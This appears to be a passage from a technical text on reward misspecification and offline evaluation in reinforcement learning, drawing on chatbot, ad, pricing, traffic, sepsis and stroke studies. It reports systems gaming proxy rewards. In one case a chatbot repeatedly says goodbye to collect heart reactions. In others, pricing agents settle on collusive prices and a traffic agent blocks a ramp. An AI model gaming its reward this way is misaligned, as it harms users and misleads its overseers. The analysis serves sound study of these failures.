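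| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Real reactions rose along with the predicted ones, so the last version would look best in a check of predictions against reactions. But people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to end conversations, and the last version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't left. The helpfulness score comes from another learned model, so the 16% is only an estimate of what users lost. The system also scores single replies rather than long-run returns, but an accurate Q-value for the same reward would miss the same problem.

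### Where the gap comes from

Sometimes the reward leaves out something that matters. Pinterest uses reinforcement learning to set the weights in the formula that ranks its advertisements. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, tested several rewards on live traffic. The full reward adds estimated revenue to an estimate of value to users, with weights that depend on the type of campaign. A second version counts only revenue. A third adds clicks to revenue, with the same weights for every campaign and no weight on purchases. The table shows changes relative to manual tuning:

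| Reward | Revenue | Click-through rate | Clicks over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and clicks | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

The revenue-only agent did what it was rewarded for, and the engineers saw the downside only because they also tracked measures that weren't part of the reward. This agent learns its policy directly, without a value function, so errors in learned values can't explain the difference.

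The third row shows the effect of *badly weighted terms*. Revenue and clicks both matter to the company, but this reward gave clicks too much weight in campaigns where advertisers pay for something else.

A reward can also omit effects on people outside the company. A pricing agent is rewarded for the seller's profit, regardless of what customers lose. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can settle permanently on prices above the competitive level without communication, shared data or any instruction to collude. Many economists attributed such prices to learned punishment, in which each agent retaliates when the other undercuts it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices in a simulated market with two sellers, but the punishment explanation failed their tests. Prices stayed high because the agents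 never tried undercutting, although it could have been profitable. If so, the high prices came from both inaccurate value estimates and a misaligned reward, and an agent with more accurate estimates might have charged customers less.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites field evidence from a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software may not have used Q-learning, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, found little evidence that the algorithm is widespread in real pricing.

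A third cause of this gap is the use of a quick measure in place of a slow outcome. YouTube's earlier recommender learned its policy directly, but a newer ranking model on its watch page learns Q-values. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, the newer model's reward comes from behaviour within a session, while signs of satisfaction take days or weeks to appear. They warn that a model can get better at predicting a poorly defined reward while users become less satisfied. Similarly, some sepsis programs are rewarded when organ-failure scores or blood lactate improve, but Yu and Huang (2023) note in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that these short-term improvements don't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

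Finally, a system can change the behavior it measures. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to use it less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made randomly chosen users more likely to see videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use among these users rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

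Luo and colleagues trace this to the recommender's learning. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those users liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed those users more of that kind of content. The researchers infer this from viewing logs and differences between users, which are consistent with the explanation but don't show the recommender's internal updates. If they are right, the recommender correctly learned what kept people watching, but its engagement reward couldn't reflect that this was a failure for a campaign about sleep.

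### Why hard selection favours the gap

Suppose a company scores five notification policies by their proxy return, and a careful survey later finds what each was worth to users:

| Policy | Proxy return | Worth | Proxy minus worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| B | 30 | 32 | −2 |
| C | 38 | 36 | 2 |
| D | 44 | 34 | 10 |
| E | 50 | 12 | 38 |

Across policies A to D, the proxy and the worth have a correlation of 0.89, so a company that had run only those four would have good reason to trust the proxy. If it chose at random from all five policies, the average worth would be 27.6. Excluding the policy with the lowest proxy score raises the average to 28.5, so mild selection helps. But choosing at random between the two policies with the highest proxy scores lowers it to 23, and always choosing the top one lowers it to 12.

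A policy can get a high proxy score because it is valuable or because the proxy overstates its value. Selecting harder for proxy score increases the share of overstated policies among those chosen. The optimiser's curse is similar, but its excess is an estimation error that more data can shrink. Policy E actually earns its proxy reward of 50, so more data would not remove the gap between that reward and the policy's real value.

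A small flaw in the reward can be enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a flawed reward as

$$r=\alpha\,q+(1-\alpha)\,s$$

where q is what people want, s is a feature that the reward counts by mistake, and α is the degree of alignment. With α = 0.9, the reward looks nearly right. But if an agent can raise q by at most 10 and s by 1,000, then the most it can gain from q is 9 points, while s offers 100.

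### Larger networks, worse outcomes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of how this depends on the strength of the agent. They wrote a "true" reward for each of four simulations, trained agents on nine proxies for these rewards, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | How the proxy differed | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
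|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaced commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
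| Atari *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaced cost | Yes | No |

In the second traffic case marked "yes", the agent controlled a few cars joining a motorway from a ramp. Agents with smaller networks merged these cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Past a certain network size, agents stopped the cars on the ramp instead. Average speed rose because the far more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the people on the ramp could not complete their commute. An engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

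The proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation in most of the cases, including several that went wrong, so a high correlation in existing data is only weak evidence that optimizing the proxy will improve the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector performed close to or below chance on at least one task.

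These results come from 2022 simulations with small networks, and the nine proxies were hand-picked, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The larger Covid agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counts as a failure only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an outbreak.

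### Staying where the proxy still works

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of *reward hacking* on this pattern. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the table of five policies, the proxy worked for A to D but failed for E, which the company had never run.

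The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy. Let G be the new policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy and G̃ its gain in average proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's, and is zero if the two mixes are the same. If the new policy spends all its time on situations and actions that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions, χ² is 1. If they took up only a fifth, χ² is 4. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

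Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for this departure. Their main results, in true reward, where higher is better, include these:

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

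The penalty prevented hacking in all three cases, although in the pandemic case it recovered little of the possible gain. Penalising only differences in actions did not help with insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual each time stays close to the base policy in every decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This is a reason to be cautious about offline methods that keep actions near the recorded ones. Those methods were built to limit value error, and Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether they also prevent reward hacking.

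The best results required choosing the penalty's strength using the true reward, which a deployed system doesn't have. Engineers could estimate r if they had a way to measure the real outcome for a sample of the base policy's decisions.

Comparing predicted reward with the real outcome also requires deciding which outcome counts. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, because a poorer patient might prefer cheaper treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues used health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. Behavior that counts as misaligned in one study is therefore close to the behavior intended in the other.

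### Rewards that approve of crashing

Researchers can find some faults in a reward function without training an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In one check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half of its journey and then crashes. Of the nine reward functions they could calculate, seven scored the car that crashed higher than the parked one.

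Another check is to calculate how often a car could crash before a reward function scored driving below staying parked. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful 10-kilometre drive scores 10, and a crash halfway scores −90. Driving then scores higher on average if the car completes more than nine drives per crash, which means crashing less than once every 95 kilometres. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres per crash, a crash would have to score about −1,000,000. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States before staying parked scored higher. One of the nine was for a racing game, where that may not matter.

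Knox and colleagues accept that a huge penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to leave the parking space, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. They object to tuning the reward until the trained agent looks right, which all eight research teams that described their process had done. A reward tuned this way fits one algorithm, one length of training and one set of tests, and may have quite different effects when any of these changes.

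### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an infection severe enough to cause organ failure. Doctors raise the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but the right doses are hard to judge. The AI Clinician is a research system that learned from intensive-care records to recommend one of 25 dose combinations. Its reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not.

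Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, followed AMLAS, a safety-assurance method for machine learning, to look for dangerous recommendations. With clinical experts, they defined four hazardous scenarios and counted them in 984,269 recorded decision points:

| Hazardous choice | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the choice |
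|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 |

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in three scenarios. The difference was not statistically significant in the third row, which had only 661 cases.

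The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision in the training data and retrained the system with Q-learning. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy. To compare the three policies, they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data gathered under another policy.

| Policy | Hazardous choices | Share of decisions | Estimated value |
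|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

(The clinicians' counts by scenario add up to 22,489. One decision can fall under two scenarios, which may explain the difference.)

Retraining removed 1,150 hazardous choices, or 5.7% of the original system's total, which is a modest effect for a change meant to teach the system to avoid them. A penalty lowers the Q-value of a hazardous dose but does not rule it out. If a hazardous dose has a Q-value of 95 and the best alternative has 60, subtracting 30 leaves 65, and the system still recommends the hazardous dose.

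Although the estimated values appear to strongly support both AI policies, they don't show whether the reward was a good one. Off-policy evaluation takes the reward as given and estimates how many points a policy would earn. If the reward had been for normal blood pressure at the end of the first day, a perfect evaluation would have given a high value to a policy that achieved it, however many patients died later. Similarly, the 99.5 doesn't account for disability among survivors or deaths after day 90. It also didn't reveal the 20,079 hazardous choices, which the researchers found by counting them.

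The estimates of 99.5 and 90 are on different scales. As Festor and colleagues point out, the estimate depends directly on the reward, and only the retrained policy's reward includes the penalties. An average of one penalised decision for every three patients would explain nearly all of the 9.5-point drop without any extra deaths. The drop could also mean worse survival. Scoring both policies under the original reward would distinguish these explanations, but it would not show that the reward was right.

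It is also unclear whether the penalty corrected a value error or an omission in the reward. If leaving low blood pressure untreated kills patients, a reward based on survival already includes that harm. A system that still recommends it has probably misjudged the risk of death, perhaps because it had too few records. The penalty then makes up for the bad estimate by counting the same harm twice. But if the choice causes harm that 90-day survival doesn't capture, the penalty adds something the reward was missing. The study did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe choices, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

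The scenarios are also proxies. There is no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, and central venous pressure is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs. Some choices counted as hazardous may have been deliberate. For example, doctors may keep blood pressure abnormally high after certain brain haemorrhages, or stop treating blood pressure in a dying patient whom the researchers failed to exclude. A reduction in hazardous choices is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it leads to fewer deaths.

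### Redesigning the reward

The argument for redesigning the reward is that it addresses the cause. A better reward changes every decision, including those in situations nobody anticipated, and it can balance competing goals. At Pinterest, the reward with uniform click weights had cut revenue by 1.43% and impressions by 2.41% in campaigns where advertisers pay for impressions. After Yang and colleagues gave those campaigns their own reward, revenue rose by 0.21% and impressions by 0.33%. The gain in click-through rate shrank from 15.87% to 0.97%, but those advertisers were not paying for clicks.

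Redesigning a proxy can also bring it closer to a slow outcome. At Spotify, the full reward for a recommendation might take weeks to arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and Ciosek, 2025) combined early signals with the delayed result as each came in, and in a live test this beat both short-term proxies and waiting for the full reward. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight in training to kinds of viewing that were historically associated with long-term satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a short-video recommender partly on users' questionnaire answers. In a seven-day live test, satisfied answers became more common and dissatisfied ones less common.

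At YouTube, language-model agents now propose new rewards, which the company tests on live traffic before engineers review the results. One agent-written reward, which added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site, raised the main company-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for the part of the site where it was used by 0.17%. Wang and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed the reward human engineers had designed. These metrics are business measures, so they are also proxies for satisfaction, though slower and better ones than the reward.

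Every redesigned reward is still a proxy, and a stronger search will exploit any remaining gap between the reward and the real outcome. For example, once a company trains a system on questionnaire answers, those answers are no longer an independent check, and the company needs a separate measure that the system isn't trained to raise. Live tests are also still necessary. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a production test in which a recommender scored better on a reward model but did not significantly increase engagement.

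### Forbidding actions outright

A hard constraint removes some actions before the system compares values:

$$a=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\text{allowed}(s)}Q(s,a)$$

In the example with Q-values of 95 and 60, the system would recommend the dose valued at 60, however high the other Q-value was. Nobody has to find the right penalty, and the rule works whether the 95 is a value error or an accurate prediction of a bad reward. A doctor or regulator can also read the rule and check that the system obeys it, which is much harder with a weight inside a reward. Han and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the chatbot, counting Love reactions only if a reply's helpfulness score is high.

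The constraint should also apply during training. Otherwise the maximum in each bootstrapped target may come from a forbidden action, and the system will value states based on actions it will never be allowed to take.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. The four sepsis scenarios support this objection. A ban on maximum vasopressor doses at high blood pressure would also apply to a patient with a brain haemorrhage who needs one, and a slightly misplaced threshold would be wrong for every patient near it. Festor and colleagues also name hazards that their list leaves out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure, and constraints based on the list would not address these.

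Still, it is often easier to recognise a few clearly dangerous actions than to put a number on everything that matters. Constraints work best for those actions, provided a clinician can override them for an exceptional patient. They don't help much with the notification app's teasers, because no single message is dangerous and the harm comes from sending them every other evening for months.

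## Testing a value function before it takes control

A team that trains a value function on old records must decide whether to give it control without having seen the results of its decisions. The team therefore relies on indirect tests, but a value function can pass some of the most common ones and still be no help in choosing actions.

### A small Bellman error

The *Bellman error* is the gap between a Q-value and its own bootstrapped target:

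$$\epsilon(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Engineers can estimate it from a log, whereas value error requires true values that they rarely have. The true values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere, so a small Bellman error looks reassuring. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed why it shouldn't be. If Δ is the value error, then

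$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

Errors in the same direction at successive steps therefore largely cancel. Suppose two networks have learned these values for the notification app under the alternating policy:

| | Rested, send | Saturated, wait | Size of value error | Size of Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A | 60 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
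| Network B | 54 | 36 | 4 | 7.2 |

Network A's predictions are 10 too high in both states, but its targets are 8 too high, so its Bellman error is only 2. Network B's predictions are closer to the truth, but their errors have opposite signs and so add together in the Bellman error. An engineer who chose the network with the lower Bellman error would get the worse predictions. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100, even on data from the policy itself.

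When the log has gaps, a low Bellman error no longer indicates, even loosely, that the values are accurate. When the app learned from a log with no messages to saturated users, the value of every recorded action matched its target exactly, yet the values were far too high. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that infinitely many wrong value functions can have zero Bellman error on a log that lacks a step the policy would go on to take.

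The researchers then tested two training methods on simulated robots. One method minimises the Bellman error directly, by adjusting the Q-value and its target together. The other, *fitted Q evaluation*, holds the target fixed while it adjusts the Q-value, and then refreshes the target. Both had to estimate the value of an expert policy from logs in which half of the actions were random. The table gives squared Bellman errors, and value errors as a fraction of the average true value:

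| Robot | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On every robot, the direct method had by far the lower Bellman error but the higher value error. Bellman error is still useful for comparing networks trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data, where a lower Bellman error tended to go with a lower value error. It can't rank networks trained in different ways, or networks tested on decisions the policy didn't make.

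### Higher values, better survival

Medical studies often use a different check, grouping patients by predicted value and looking at what happened to each group. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), survival rose with the predicted return across 20 groups of patients from an American intensive-care database. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that kidney injuries were less common after operations with higher predicted returns. An earlier version of the check, in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022), showed that predicted values for patients who died fell as death approached.

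A chart in which survival rises with predicted value shows that a network can recognise patients in danger, but not that it can rank treatments. A network that ignores treatment could produce the same chart. For example, if the reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 90% of mildly ill patients and 60% of severely ill patients survive, the network could output 0.8 for every mild case and 0.2 for every severe one, whatever the dose. Survival would still rise with predicted value, as it should. If the network also added 0.01 to the value of withholding the drug, the chart would hardly change, but a policy that chose the action with the highest predicted value would withhold the drug from everyone.

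Nothing in the surgery or glucocorticoid studies suggests that their models work like this, but the check wouldn't reveal it if they did. In the glucocorticoid study, the survival chart also came from a separate network that estimated the value of clinicians' decisions, so it didn't test the network that recommends doses.

A related check compares the dose each patient received with the dose the model would have recommended. Adiyeke and colleagues report that kidney injury was rarest when the two agreed. But Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that a bad policy can easily pass this check. They trained a policy on records of sepsis patients and plotted mortality against the difference between given and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero. They got the same U-shaped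 curve for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

The plot again mostly reflected how ill the patients were. For the policy that never treats, the difference between the recommended and actual dose is just the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. The other two curves looked similar because most of the available dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses in the records.

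### Reweighting the records

A better test asks how patients would have fared under the new policy. Off-policy evaluation tries to answer this from the old records, and its simplest form, *importance weighting*, keeps the real outcomes but changes how much each one counts. The weight for patient n is

$$w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here π_e is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and π_b is the probability that the clinicians would. The product runs over all the decisions in the patient's stay. With R_n as the patient's return, there are two common estimates of the policy's value:

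$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_n w_nR_n\qquad\text{or}\qquad\hat V=\frac{\sum_n w_nR_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Suppose the notification app messaged saturated users on 10% of evenings, and the new policy always messages them. An evening with a message then has a weight of 10, and an evening without one has a weight of zero. For three such decisions in a row, only one record in 1,000 is usable, and its weight is 1,000.

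The first estimate is right on average, but a few huge weights can dominate it. In the sepsis data, where no policy's value could lie outside ±100, Gottesman and colleagues got unweighted estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The second estimate, *weighted importance sampling*, varies less but has a bias that shrinks only as the sample grows.

Both also require an estimate of how clinicians behaved, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) stresses that the quality of the result depends critically on how precise that estimate is. If doctors chose a dose 2% of the time and the analysts' model puts it at 1%, the weight doubles, and errors like this multiply over a long stay.

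Fitted Q evaluation avoids the weights. It trains a new Q-function for a fixed policy π by repeatedly minimising

$$\frac1{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in D}\Big(Q(s,a)-\big[\,r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',\pi(s'))\,\big]\Big)^2$$

where D is the log and Q̄ is the fixed copy from the previous round. The policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of its first decisions. Because the target contains no maximum, this avoids the selection bias of Q-learning. It can use every record, including those of patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy. However, whenever the policy picks a dose that the log lacks, the target again contains an extrapolated value.

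Fitted Q evaluation is still a much better guide than the values the system learned in training. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two on records from a Korean stroke registry. Over about 450 training runs, the improvement over doctors estimated from the trained networks' own values was 5 to 131 times the estimate from fitted Q evaluation.

*Doubly robust* estimates combine the two approaches. They start from a model's prediction and use weighted records to correct it. Working backwards from the end of each record,

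$$\hat D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma\,\hat D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here D̂ is the corrected value, V̂ is the model's value for the actions the new policy would take, and ρ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at that step. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 records a message was sent to a saturated user, and that the model predicts a return of 44 for sending but the actual returns averaged 37. If each record is treated as a single decision, its estimate starts at 44. With ρ = 10, each of the 100 messages adds an average correction of 10 × (37 − 44) = −70. Averaged over all 1,000 records, the correction is −7, which lowers the estimate to 37.

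The method has this name because its estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. But without any recorded messages, there would be no correction and the estimate would stay at 44.

### How many patients count

A large database can provide very little evidence about a policy that differs from past practice. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

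If 1,000 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 1,000. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 100 others each have a weight of 1, it is 200²/10,100, or about 4.

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, provide an extreme case. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help to prevent delirium in intensive care. The researchers used conservative Q-learning to recommend a dose every six hours, and tested the model on 2,531 admissions of 2,416 patients in Seoul. The effective sample size was 3.33 admissions. In a second test, on 274 admissions in Salzburg, it was 8. The estimated returns were as follows, with 95% intervals for the model:

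| Test | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) |
| Seoul, weighted importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) |
| Salzburg, fitted Q evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 (0.139 to 0.236) |
| Salzburg, weighted importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) |

For Seoul, the model scores higher than the clinicians under only one of the two methods. For Salzburg, the model's weighted estimate is higher than the clinicians', but its interval extends to 2.667, above the maximum possible return of 1. The narrow intervals in the other rows are no more trustworthy, because they come from resampling the patients and leave out any error in valuing doses that the records rarely contain. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effective samples are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

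Adiyeke and colleagues also used a form of weighted importance sampling. The learned policy scored higher than the physicians' actual treatments, a random policy and a policy of giving no drugs. The main text doesn't give an effective sample size, so readers can't tell how many of the 15,835 test operations support that ranking.

### Testing the method on a known answer

Analysts already know the value of the clinicians' own policy, because its average return is in the records. If an evaluation method can't reproduce that value, analysts have little reason to trust its estimates for other policies.

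The dexmedetomidine study does badly on this test. Every importance weight is 1 for the clinicians' policy, so the weighted estimate of 0.283 is the average recorded return in Seoul. Fitted Q evaluation gave −0.051 for the same policy. That is too low by about 0.33, a large error compared with the 0.44 advantage reported for the model. Across the five subsets used for testing, the recorded average stayed between 0.27 and 0.29, while the fitted Q evaluation estimates ranged from −0.57 to 0.44.

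In the glucocorticoid study, fitted Q evaluation estimated a value of 1.84 for the clinicians and 1.94 for the model. The final reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died. One version of the reward also included a daily bonus of up to 0.15 for improvement, for at most seven days. Even if every patient had earned the maximum bonus every day, the clinicians' average would have been only about 1.3. The reported values are hard to reconcile with the reward as Zhang and colleagues describe it, so the difference of 0.10 is weak evidence that the model is better.

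A similar calculation can show when an estimate of the new policy's value is implausible. In the sepsis data, a mortality rate of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality to about 50. Gottesman and colleagues point out that an estimate of 70, which their model-based method could produce, would mean saving every patient and cutting the average stay by more than half.

### Why never treating can look best

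Gottesman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The policy appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors', but the estimate was based only on patients who had received neither treatment, most of whom had needed neither.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and go untreated, and 5% of them die. The other 800 are severely ill and all receive treatment, and 25% of them die. Overall mortality is 21%, but the estimate for never treating is 5%. Reweighting can't correct this estimate because no severely ill patients went untreated. If some had, and the records showed how ill they were, large weights would let them represent the rest of the severely ill.

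A learned policy can exploit the same gap. Gottesman and colleagues trained one that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly tried, looked better by comparison.

The patients who match a policy can be unusual in other ways, too. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. That figure counts every patient with a non-zero weight, so the effective sample size by the formula above would be even smaller. The matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay involves fewer decisions on which the doctors and the policy could differ. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched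 only 167 patients.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights and evaluating policies that stay close to current practice. They also suggest letting a policy offer several acceptable treatments instead of one, which makes far more records usable and leaves the doctor a choice.

### A projected fall in deaths from septic shock

A large effective sample doesn't correct for unrecorded differences between patients. Vasopressin is a second-line drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock, and doctors disagree about when to start it. OVISS, a study published in *JAMA* in 2025, used a reinforcement learning model to recommend when to start the drug. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected that following the model would reduce mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients would otherwise die,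 that would lower mortality to about 26%.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to read such a study. They praise its tests on three outside datasets and its many sensitivity analyses. Their main concern is *unmeasured confounding*, in which something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. The OVISS data did not include antibiotics, bacterial cultures or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. If doctors who start vasopressin early also tend to give the right antibiotics early, the model's estimate of vasopressin's benefit may include lives that the antibiotics saved.

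The *E-value* measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a common outcome such as death from septic shock, the risk ratio is roughly the square root of the odds ratio. Inverting the odds ratio of 0.81 to put it above 1 gives a risk ratio of 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46. A factor that made both early vasopressin and survival 46% more likely could therefore explain the entire benefit. Prompt, appropriate antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of that size.

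Murray and colleagues raise other doubts. OVISS compared its model with simple rules that start vasopressin late, for example once the dose of norepinephrine, the first-line drug, exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A rule based on current guidelines, which suggest about 0.25, would have been harder to beat. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death but added a point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so many small gains could offset a death. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found at most a small effect on mortality (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). Better timing could explain a larger benefit, as some earlier studies suggest, but a projection from records can't establish this.

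### When severity enters through the reward

A high E-value is not enough either. Rhee's stroke study used records of 44,894 patients to try to improve the choice of drugs that prevent further clots. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later. With an added penalty for early deterioration, fitted Q evaluation estimated an improvement over doctors of 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37, which is a robust result by the usual standards.

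Rhee then used each patient's condition before treatment to predict their outcomes, and subtracted the predictions from the reward. The improvement fell to 0.0025, which was not statistically significant. When the outcome was disability after one year, the improvement fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

This shouldn't happen if the estimates are accurate. A forecast that depends only on a patient's condition at admission changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is better or by how much. (The three-month reward changed in other ways too, but the one-year reward did not.) The advantage disappeared, which suggests that some of the treatment effect estimated by the method was actually variation in how ill patients were.

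Rhee estimates that the correction may also remove about a quarter of a real treatment effect. But even the original 0.0101 was only 6% of the smallest difference considered clinically important, so the correction made little practical difference. The effective sample size for importance weighting was about 94 patients, so there was no good way to check the result independently. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that includes all of these tests, and notes that three widely cited medical studies, including the AI Clinician, did not report fitted Q evaluation.

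### Designing a policy that records can test

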